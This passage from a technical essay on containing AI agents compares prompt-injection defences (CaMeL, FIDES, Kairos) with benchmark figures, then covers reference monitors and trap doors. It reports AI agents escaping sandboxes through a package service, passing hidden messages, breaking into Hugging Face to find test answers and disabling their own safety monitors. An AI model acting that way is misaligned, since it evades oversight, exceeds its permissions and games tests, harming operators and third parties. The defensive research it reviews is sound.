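CaMeL also depends on knowing which text came from the user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three CaMeL agents in which a coordinator asked one agent to search a database and another to send messages. The coordinator copied a summary of the database records into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words, including an instruction that the researchers had planted in the database. It emailed job applicants' details to an outsider, even though all three agents had run CaMeL correctly. The researchers fixed the problem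 by passing untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model cannot read.

### FIDES: labels that spread

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft. FIDES lets the planning model choose each step after the previous one has finished. It gives every piece of data one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists who may read it.

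As with the labels in the third chapter, combined data gets the stricter label of each kind. It is trusted only if all its sources were, and only people who could read every source may read it. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the sets of people who may read $x$ and $y$, then the readers of anything computed from both are

$$R_z = R_x \cap R_y$$

Suppose Baker, Cole and Bob may read the notes, and Baker, Bob and the office's accountant may read the fuel budget. Then only Baker and Bob may read a summary of both.

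Nobody can trace which parts of its input a language model used, so FIDES assumes that it used all of them. If the notes entered the conversation directly, FIDES would treat everything the model wrote afterwards as untrusted, and the policy would block any important action.

FIDES therefore hides the notes from the planning model. When a tool returns text less trusted than the conversation, FIDES stores it and shows the model only a name for it, such as "#notes". The model can pass this name to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the text. It can also read the text directly, but the conversation then becomes permanently untrusted.

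For Baker's request, the planning model asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and for the name of the document, and receives two more names for hidden values. It fetches the document and calls the email tool, still without having read a word of the notes. FIDES then checks the call against one or both of two policies:

- **Trusted action:** the decision to call the tool, and any detail that the policy singles out, such as the recipient, must come from trusted data.
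- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it.

The email to Bob fails the trusted-action policy because his address came from the notes, but it passes the permitted-flow policy because he may read both the notes and the budget. An email to the outsider fails both. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a tool that sends data out has to satisfy only one of the two policies, so Bob would get his document.

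Allowing an action that satisfies either policy can still leak data, though. If Baker types Bob's address himself, the trusted-action policy can allow the email regardless of its contents, so a planted line that changes the document's name could cause the payroll file to be sent to Bob. Requiring both policies would prevent this, but it would also block the original email, because Bob's address came from the notes.

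FIDES lets untrusted text affect a decision in a more limited way. Suppose Baker asks the agent to book a meeting if one of his emails requests it. The quarantined model reads the emails and can answer only yes or no, which gives an attacker at most one bit of influence over the planning model. A policy can allow that much influence without letting the planning model read the emails itself.

The labels follow data as the agent copies it, but they don't account for what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of tools. The guarantee is therefore weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

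### Kairos: holding an action until there is more evidence

CaMeL and FIDES check tool calls. Kairos instead puts the whole agent in a virtual machine and checks the file operations and network requests that cross the machine's boundary. It works with an unmodified agent, including one whose source code is secret.

Hempel and colleagues separate confinement from authorisation. Confinement gives three guarantees, which hold even if the agent is entirely hostile:

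1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

These guarantees assume that the virtual machine has no other exits and that the monitor and the computer it runs on work correctly. They also assume that the company providing the model doesn't cooperate with the attacker, because the monitor lets all traffic to that company through. They don't cover covert channels or harm from the text of the agent's answers.

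None of this determines which effects the monitor should release. For authorisation, whoever runs the system writes a policy that lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. The monitor then does one of three things with each effect:

- It **refuses** the effect if an explicit rule forbids it.
- It **releases** the effect if the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the command to run, come from trusted sources and the destination may receive the data.
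- It **defers** the decision in all other cases.

The monitor defers different types of effect in different ways. It applies file changes to a copy that only the agent can see. If the reply to a network request would only report success, the monitor holds the request back and gives the agent a stand-in reply so that it can continue. It can't defer a request to fetch a web page, because the agent needs the page to continue, so it has to get a decision immediately. Kairos is thus an edit automaton when it can hold effects back, with the limits that Ligatti and colleagues described.

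Bob's address appears only in the notes, so the monitor holds the email to him while the agent continues as if it had been sent. If the agent also follows the planted instruction, the monitor holds the payroll email too. A decision oracle, as Hempel and colleagues call it, then decides whether to release each email. The oracle can be a person, but in their tests it was a second language model without tools. It receives Baker's request, the policy, a record of the agent's actions, the untrusted text involved and the source of each value. It should release the email to Bob and refuse the payroll email, and the monitor then tells the agent that the payroll email was never sent.

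If Baker had typed Bob's address himself and the policy let Bob receive the budget, the monitor would have released the email without consulting the oracle. The oracle would have had little information on which to base its decision if an attacker had put his own address in place of Bob's in the notes.

Waiting helps most when an action's purpose becomes clear later. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent reads an online guide with instructions to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its work. Many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. The monitor lets the agent install the hook in the temporary copy. When the agent next saves its work, the script tries to send a private key to an outside server. The policy blocks that request, and the oracle, which now has evidence of what the hook does, discards the hook.

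The oracle can release only what the policy deferred. It can't overturn a refusal, and the monitor treats an unreadable answer as a refusal. But the oracle has to read text that the attacker may have written, so the attacker can try to influence its answer. Hempel and colleagues therefore leave the oracle out of the TCB for confinement and make no guarantee about authorisation.

The monitor's record of sources is also approximate. The monitor can't follow a value through the model, so it compares text at the edge of the virtual machine. It trusts an address if the same text, ignoring capitalisation and spaces, appeared in a trusted source. An agent could evade the check for sensitive data by encoding the payroll file before sending it. Authorisation in Kairos assumes that an agent may follow planted instructions but won't deliberately disguise data.

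### What the designs stop and what they complete

Most researchers test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel. In the attack tests, an attacker has planted instructions in the data the agent reads. Hempel and colleagues used 629 combinations of a task and an attack. In the table, a harmless task is one without an attack. In the Progent system, a language model uses the user's request to write rules for tool calls.

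| Defence, with GPT-4.1 as the agent | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after untrusted text | 44.6% | 87.6% |
| A classifier that looks for planted instructions | 9.5% | 40.1% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Strict Kairos, refusing every doubtful effect | no measurable difference from Kairos | 42.7% |
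| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

CaMeL and the strict version of Kairos completed similar shares of the tasks, although CaMeL controls a program and Kairos checks the edge of a machine. Both can refuse an action because untrusted text supplied an important detail, and ordinary tasks often depend on such details. CaMeL probably failed some tasks for another reason, since its planning model also has to write a working program.

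Adding the oracle to strict Kairos doubled the number of completed tasks without measurably increasing the number of successful attacks. This suggests that the policy itself released most of the successful attacks. On harmless tasks, the policy released 83 per cent of effects without consulting the oracle, and the oracle wrongly refused only one of the rest.

These tests provide little evidence about the three confinement guarantees. AgentDojo's tools exist only in memory, so the researchers turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. They ran each configuration only once, so small differences between results could be due to chance.

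This comparison did not include FIDES. Costa and colleagues tested it separately with the older model GPT-4o, and 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES with its policies switched on, but Costa and colleagues examined them by hand and decided that none was a real violation. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the ordinary agent completed about 84 per cent of harmless tasks without policies and 42 per cent with them. FIDES completed 50 per cent with policies.

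Many of the tasks that FIDES failed were ones it was supposed to block. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for instance to schedule a payment. Once the agent has read the file, FIDES treats the conversation as untrusted and its policy blocks the payment. The policy depends on where an instruction came from, so it can't distinguish an instruction in a legitimate bill from one planted by an attacker.

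The designs also differ in how many tokens and how much time they use. CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent, according to its own figures, cited by Hempel and colleagues. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter or rearrange text. Kairos used 17.7 per cent more tokens on harmless tasks and 33.6 per cent more under attack, and its oracle accounted for all of the increase. In the real virtual machine, Kairos's checks added about two milliseconds to each file operation.

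### Why CaMeL did better in its own tests

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, a loss of 7 percentage points. Hempel and colleagues measured a loss of nearly 45 points. Their paper doesn't explain the difference, but several causes are plausible.

How many tasks CaMeL completes depends partly on how well the model can program. An ordinary agent can call a tool, look at the result and correct itself, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle the result before seeing one. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 downloadable models, most of them small. On eight of them, more than 15 per cent of runs ended without a working program, and on the worst model 68 per cent did. CaMeL completed 24.9 per cent of harmless tasks on average, against 59.4 per cent without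 a defence. Only 20 of 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded against CaMeL.

Tool descriptions matter too. AgentDojo's standard descriptions don't specify what form a tool's result will take, so the planning model would have to guess. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, both the original CaMeL tests and their own needed these details added.

Hempel and colleagues also enforced CaMeL's policies with nobody available to approve a blocked action, which would lower the score if the original tests had been more lenient. But Kolluri and colleagues say the original figures count only tasks the agent finished without human help, so approvals may explain little of the gap. None of these papers measures how much each cause contributed.

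### Open-ended tasks and attackers who adapt

AgentDojo's tasks are fairly predictable, and its attacks don't change in response to a defence, so Hempel and colleagues also used two harder tests. AgentDyn has 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent discovers what to do as it goes. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get past the defence. The table combines their results for Kairos with the test creators' figures for the other defences. The agent's model was GPT-4o for AgentDyn and the smaller GPT-4o-mini for AutoDojo.

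| Defence | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: harmless tasks completed | AutoDojo: attacks that succeeded | AutoDojo: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Repeating the request | 31.2% | 63.3% | 36.3% | 59.6% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| Kairos | 1.7% | 51.7% | 8.8% | 65.3% |

Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of the AgentDyn comparison because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins. Progent blocked nearly all useful work on these tasks, while Kairos completed almost as many harmless tasks as the undefended agent.

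When an attack was under way on AgentDyn, Kairos completed 37.1 per cent of the users' tasks, compared with 55.5 per cent for the undefended agent. Later steps often needed the real result of an action that the monitor was still holding. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90 per cent of their usual success rate, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62 per cent.

The attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. The oracle treated the attacker's text in the document as part of what the user wanted. AutoDojo's attacker learns only whether each attempt worked. An attacker who knew how the oracle worked could tailor text to get past it, so 8.8 per cent is not an upper limit.

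### Results on newer models

Most of these figures come from old models (GPT-4o appeared in 2024 and GPT-4.1 in April 2025). Hempel and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B, a downloadable model from 2026, and found a similar pattern. Without a defence, 28.3 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 87.0 per cent of harmless tasks. With CaMeL, 0.4 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 40.4 per cent of harmless tasks. With Kairos, the figures were 1.3 and 84.6 per cent.

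Peters-Gill and colleagues tested two 2026 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

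The newer models resisted these attacks so well on their own that CaMeL had little left to stop. They aren't immune, however. AgentDojo's attacks have been public since 2024, and the researchers cite large-scale tests with adaptive attackers in which some attacks succeeded against every leading model. The practical benefit of a design like CaMeL now depends more on attacks that aren't in any benchmark, which are hard to measure.

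The drop in task completion under CaMeL also shrinks as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests used CaMeL without any policies on data, so the drop comes from fixing the program in advance. Policies would block some further tasks, however good the model was at programming.

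A better model doesn't necessarily write better security rules. Xu and colleagues compared systems in which the agent's own model writes part of the defence. In Progent, the model writes the rules on what to allow, and its mistakes let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. In two model families, more attacks got past Progent as the models got larger, because larger models were more likely to follow planted instructions and the rules they wrote didn't offset this. In CaMeL, the model writes the program but people write the policies, so the model's mistakes mostly result in fewer completed tasks.

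In CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own design, the model must list every action that changes something before it reads any untrusted text. The model writes no rules; ordinary code checks that the user's request contains each recipient, amount and file name. None of 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded. CapLite completed 28.1 per cent of harmless tasks, about as many as CaMeL, using less than a fifth of the tokens. Baker's request contains neither Bob's address nor the document's name, so CapLite would have to ask Baker to confirm both.

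### Who decides the doubtful cases?

Asking the user is the usual way to complete tasks that fixed rules would block. Kolluri and colleagues argue that many comparisons of defended and undefended agents are unfair because they leave out the user. Researchers usually test the defended agent without human help and let the undefended agent do anything, but in practice people often have to approve an undefended agent's important actions one at a time.

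They therefore counted approvals. Their ordinary agent needed approval for every important action, while agents with labels needed it only when an action broke the policy. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the policies so it can plan around them. The table gives their AgentDojo results with GPT-5.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
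|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Prudentia completed about as many tasks with no approvals as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. Better planning can therefore recover some of the work that fixed rules block, without weakening the rules. To do this, Prudentia needs longer instructions and more steps.

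Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But endorsing a text makes all of it trusted. If Baker endorsed the meeting notes without noticing the planted line, the rules would no longer protect the payroll file from that line.

The experiments assumed that a person would always approve the right actions and stop the wrong ones. Real users get tired of approval requests and start to accept them without reading. An approval can also be too broad. In Dongol's example, the user approves the next email, whatever it contains. A planted instruction can make the model use up that approval by sending private data, and the monitor then refuses the reply that the user meant to approve. Approving the exact recipient and text prevents that leak, but someone has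 to read them.

Baker and Kairos's oracle can both consider what a request means when they approve an action, so they can tell that Bob probably wants the fuel budget and that a stranger should not get the payroll file. A rule about sources and readers ignores meaning, so no wording in the notes can create an exception to it. For the same reason, it can't distinguish Bob's real address from a false one in the same file. If a person or a model decides such cases, the document reaches Bob, but an attacker can try to influence the decision.

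## Can the monitor be kept out of the model's reach?

Ordinary processors can keep a monitor out of a program's reach, and the protection works the same way however capable the program is. But it covers only what engineers have put behind it. In an incident that came to light in July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a supporting service to reach the internet from test machines that had no direct internet access. OpenAI had not treated that service as part of its security boundary.

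### How the hardware protects a monitor

A monitor and the programs it checks usually share the same processor and memory chips. The processor keeps them apart by running the kernel, which contains the monitor, in a privileged mode and the other programs in an unprivileged mode. In unprivileged mode, the processor rejects any instruction that could change the protection, such as one that alters which memory a program can use.

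Those programs also cannot address the monitor's memory. The processor translates each address a program uses into a physical memory location, using a table that the kernel has filled in. This table is a modern version of the descriptors that the Anderson panel favoured. If it gives a program no usable entry for the monitor's memory, the program cannot produce an address that leads there. The table is in protected memory, so the program cannot add the entry.

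Programs still have to make requests of the kernel. A program does this by triggering a trap, which switches the processor to privileged mode and at the same time jumps to an address that the kernel chose when the machine started. The program decides when to make a request and what to ask for, but privileged mode always begins with the kernel's code. If a program could switch modes and continue with its own code, the two modes would be useless. Forbidden instructions and addresses also cause traps, as does a timer, which stops a program from monopolizing the processor by running in an endless loop.

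Suppose a program started by Baker's agent tries to change its own row of the access table. However clever the program is, the processor finds no usable entry for that address, abandons the write and hands control to the kernel, which can end the program.

Many checks on agents don't have this protection. A hook in the harness often runs as an ordinary program under Baker's account, with its settings in a file Baker can change. The agent's shell has Baker's permissions, so it can change the file too, as some of the coding agents in Li and colleagues' tests could. Engineers can avoid this by running the check under a separate account, in the kernel or outside the agent's virtual machine. Many processors have a further privileged mode for virtual machine monitors, and a check running in that mode is protected even if the agent takes over the operating system inside the virtual machine.

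Even a well-placed monitor can lose its protection if it contains a flaw, if somebody corrupted it before installation, or if another trusted component has more authority than anyone realizes.

### A flaw in Multics

The hardware lets the monitor change its own memory, so a program can do damage by getting the monitor to make the change, as happened on Multics. Van Vleck recalls in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that testers from MITRE and the Air Force met with him and handed him a slip of paper with his own password on it.

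The testers had found a mistake in an obsolete entry point to the operating system, left over from a student's thesis project. A program making a request often passes an address for the kernel to use. The kernel can write almost anywhere, so it has to check that the program could have used that address itself. The old entry point handled these addresses incorrectly, and the testers used it to make the kernel modify itself. They then installed a tool that could read any file and change any location in memory.

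Saltzer and Schroeder responded by proposing a hardware change so that the processor would make this check automatically. Honeywell built it into the next Multics machine, the 6180. Van Vleck writes that nobody ever found a back door in a 6180 Multics. One may have gone unnoticed, but the hardware change guarded against a whole class of mistakes, while an ordinary repair would have fixed only one entry point.

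### Trap doors in the compiler

A programmer can also corrupt software while writing it, before the hardware can protect it. Anderson worried that a programmer might hide a trap door that opened when an accomplice typed a particular string of characters. Requiring security clearances for an application's programmers would not remove this danger, because the trap door could be in the software the application runs on.

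Karger and Schell's 1974 report on the Multics tests mentioned, in a few lines, that somebody could hide one in the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the idea famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. It works in three steps:

1. The attacker alters the compiler so that whenever it translates the monitor, it adds a hidden way past the checks. The monitor's source code stays clean, so nobody will find the trap door by reading it.
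2. The attacker adds a second alteration. Whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it puts both alterations into the new compiler.
3. The attacker removes both alterations from the compiler's source code. Anyone who now rebuilds the compiler from this clean source, using the altered version, gets another altered compiler.

The Air Force insisted on receiving the source code for all of Multics, so it could in theory inspect every line and rebuild the system. Van Vleck points out that this was no guarantee unless the Air Force also wrote its own compiler from scratch. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

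This is too pessimistic as a practical rule. One defence is to rebuild the compiler using a second, unrelated compiler and compare the result with the original. If the compiler always produces the same output from the same source, the two should match exactly, and an attacker could hide an alteration only by corrupting both compilers in compatible ways. The seL4 group's proof about its compiled kernel goes further, because it holds regardless of what the compiler did. It still requires trust in the tools that check the proof, but a compiler's author would have difficulty anticipating them.

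### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI tests how well its models can break into software by giving them tasks inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of these sandboxes had no internet access. The agents sometimes needed extra software packages, so the sandboxes could reach a shared internal service that downloaded packages from the internet. The cryptographer Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, describes this service as the agents' only permitted way out to a network.

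From May on, agents exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep most of them apart. In July, agents working on security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to the tests. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

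A failure of the package service could break the sandbox's "no internet access" policy, so the service was by definition part of the trusted computing base, whether or not anyone had listed it there. It failed all three of the Anderson panel's requirements. The last column of the table matches these requirements with changes that OpenAI has since described.

| Requirement | How the package service failed | What OpenAI changed |
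|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | The sandbox had no direct connection, but the service passed on requests that the policy should have stopped | Frontier training now runs offline, with a barrier around the whole cluster |
| Tamper-proof | Agents gained administrator rights over the service | OpenAI removed vulnerable shared services, cut standing privileges and added stronger isolation |
| Verifiable | The service was another company's product and had flaws that nobody knew about | OpenAI's own models continually attack the boundary, but there is no proof that it holds |

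OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, but the agents found flaws the tests had missed. Anderson found little reassurance in failed attacks because testing can miss flaws in this way.

Early repairs didn't last, either. When the agents' heavy use crashed the service in early July, OpenAI removed exposed passwords, blocked one known route to higher privileges and rebuilt the service, erasing the agents' messages in the process. The rebuilt service was still shared and still had its own internet connection, and by July 8 the agents were back on the internet and had a new way to exchange messages.

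Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Some agents read the messages and declined to take part. The agents were not spies, but a sandbox has to withstand a program that tries too hard to finish its work as well as a spy's program. The incident therefore supports the Anderson panel's decision to set motive aside.

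People also missed chances to stop the agents. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the crash in July didn't know what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company had failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the newer version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

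### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) addresses the central mistake with a rule that one compromised program or service should not be enough to open a route to the internet. OpenAI also removed some shared services, which is usually safer than hardening them because agents cannot get out through a service they cannot reach.

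OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. If an investigator reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The detectors raise an alarm about an action instead of deciding beforehand whether it may happen, so they are not a reference monitor.

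On September 20, soon after the new arrangements took effect, an agent in a training environment found a gap in the settings of another supporting service, which looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and blocked the route in two independent layers.

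Detection had improved greatly since May, when warning signs led to no action for weeks. But OpenAI had again overlooked a supporting service with an outside connection. Engineers tend to think of package downloads and address lookups as background infrastructure, so they are easy to leave out when listing the parts of a system that must be secure.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had used its strongest models to attack its rebuilt training environment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

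OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes three layers around models in training: a sandbox that limits each model's permissions, a virtual machine around the sandbox, and a network barrier around the whole cluster. According to 日本時事新聞, a central control system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into his program. If the control system fails, the models' output stops.

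The 35-second delay occurs because the servers briefly cache each job's permission to run, a kind of shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

### When models write the monitor

These layers protect models in training. Before releasing a model, OpenAI also lets its staff use it for everyday work outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access the company would have rejected a year earlier.

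AI now writes much of the code at the leading laboratories, and that may include some of the monitor's code. A model with access to the monitor's source code can change the next version before anyone installs it, without having to get past the processor's protection. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions overzealously or evading oversight, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

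The Anderson panel relied on clearances to keep dishonest programmers away from the security code, but a model has no equivalent of a clearance. A laboratory can require a person to approve every change to the monitor and can build the final version on a machine that agents cannot reach. These measures help against changes that nobody asked for, but they help less against a subtle flaw in a long piece of code that the reviewer did ask for, especially if the reviewer relies on the model that wrote it to explain it.

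A formal proof reduces the need to trust whoever wrote the monitor. A proof checker tests every step by fixed rules, so an untrusted model could write both the monitor and the proof of its correctness. People would still have to check that the theorem states the right property. Green warns in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on AI results in cryptography, that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to the theorem's wording, and that checking the wording often takes human experts. For example, a valid proof that agents cannot write to the payroll file would not show that they cannot read it.

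Laboratories also plan to use models as guards. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. Any model whose mistake could let an agent escape is part of the trusted computing base. Using models this way may be reasonable if they catch more than people would, but it gives up the original aim of keeping models out of that base.

### Does a stronger model defeat any wrapper?

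Some people conclude from incidents like these that no wrapper can contain a sufficiently capable model. They argue that every wrapper has flaws, and a stronger model is better at finding them.

There is good evidence for the second part. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a tester who tried to contain GPT 5.6-Cyber in an ordinary virtual machine. The tester concluded that such a machine has "simply too much attack surface", meaning too many parts an attacker can reach. Even giving the machine a display added to its attack surface.

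Numbers matter as well as skill. Suppose each attempt to escape has probability $p$ of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 1 per cent with 100 attempts and about 63 per cent with 10,000. Ten thousand attempts is realistic, since OpenAI has put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem. The agents in the July incident also shared what they found, so their attempts were not independent, and later ones were more likely to succeed.

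But if $p$ is zero, the result is zero for every $n$. The weak point in the argument is therefore its first part, that every wrapper has flaws. A proof about a kernel has roughly this form, where $A$ stands for its assumptions and $r$ for any sequence of requests:

$$A \;\Rightarrow\; \forall r:\ \text{the kernel stays secure under } r$$

If the proof is correct and the assumptions hold, there is no better $r$ for a more skilful attacker to find, just as the best player in the world cannot beat someone who plays noughts and crosses without mistakes. A record of surviving attacks gives no such assurance about the next model.

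The argument still fairly describes most wrappers in use, because they rely on large pieces of software that nobody has proved correct. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a structured, evidence-based argument for the safety of a training run an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Even a proof about the kernel would not have stopped the July incident, because the agents left through the package service. An attacker who faces a proven kernel can look for a component that the proof doesn't cover, a kind of harm that its definition of "secure" leaves out, or a false assumption.

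### Assumptions under strain

Real hardware has broken the kind of assumption that seL4's proofs make about it. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let programs read the kernel's data on many processors. These processors began using data from memory before they had finished checking whether the program was allowed to read it. They discarded the forbidden result, but the attempt left traces that the program could detect by timing. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the contents of a neighbouring row, so a program can alter memory that it has no address for.

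Finding such flaws used to take rare expertise. Capable models could make that expertise common, although the flaws in OpenAI's account of the July incident were in software. A proof cannot protect against a newly discovered hardware behaviour until somebody adds that behaviour to the proof's model of the hardware. Running agents on physically separate machines, which share no processor or memory with the monitor, removes many of these routes but requires more equipment.

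A monitor may also depend on sound cryptography to confirm that an update comes from its maker, to identify a request from another computer or to protect messages in transit. In an early failure, Multics stored passwords that Van Vleck, who was "no cryptanalyst", had scrambled by squaring each one and discarding some of the digits. Once the Air Force's testers had a copy of the password file, they needed only a few hundred guesses to recover a password.

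Modern algorithms are far stronger because experts have tried for years to break them. AI models are now helping to find weaknesses too. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a substantial weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a better attack on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so even a perfect implementation would have them. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the American post-quantum standards are unaffected.

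The companies have not named the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell which monitors might depend on them. But protection inside a single machine doesn't need cryptography. A program cannot forge seL4's capabilities because the kernel keeps them in memory that the program cannot write to, and an advance in mathematics would not change that. A monitor that trusts signed messages from other computers is more exposed to such an advance.

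Engineers can replace a weak algorithm, and both companies plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027. But if an attacker forges the signature on an update before the switch, the machine may install a corrupted monitor, which could still be running afterward.

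## Can the trusted part stay small enough to verify?

In the systems people install today, the trusted part is usually too large to verify. An agent in a virtual machine typically depends on an ordinary Linux kernel, and Linux has about 19 million lines of C. But engineers can use a much smaller component for isolation, and AI has made it much easier to prove that such a component works. In 2026, two researchers at MIT used AI agents to verify a small Unix-like kernel in 102 days. People still have to decide what to prove, and proving that a monitor works doesn't show that its policy is sensible.

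### What has to work when Baker's agent runs

Suppose Baker's agent runs under Kairos, in a virtual machine with its own operating system. The agent could take over that operating system completely without breaking confinement. To keep the agent confined, Baker depends on the components in this table.

| Component | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Processor, memory and devices | Keep the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's |
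| Host Linux kernel | Run the virtual machine and enforce the firewall rule that sends its traffic to the proxy |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Give the virtual machine its simulated devices and no other access |
| OverlayFS, a part of Linux | Keep the agent's file changes apart from Baker's real files |
| File server (FUSE and virtio-fs) | Carry file requests out of the virtual machine, for the shared folder only |
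| mitmproxy | Decrypt each network request and hold it if necessary |
| Monitor and policy engine | Apply the rules and release only what they allow |
| Policy file | List the right sources, sensitive data and destinations |

Hempel and colleagues leave the policy file out of the TCB for confinement because a bad policy can release the wrong effects but can't let them bypass the monitor. Everything else in the table belongs to that TCB. They accept Anderson's requirement that the TCB be small enough to validate, but they assume theirs meets it. Most of the code comes from other projects, and Linux is far larger than the rest.

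| Software | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| seL4 | about 9,300 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | about 70,000 |
| LOCK's TCB | 115,887 |
| Linux 6.19, C code only | 19,222,910 |

The Linux figure comes from *Lines by C vs Rust* (daroc, 2026), in which an editor at the news site LWN counted lines of code without comments or blank lines. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* (sk) gives about 43.2 million for a later version because it counts every line of every file. The figure for Cloud Hypervisor is less certain, because it comes from the developers of Clone, a competing program.

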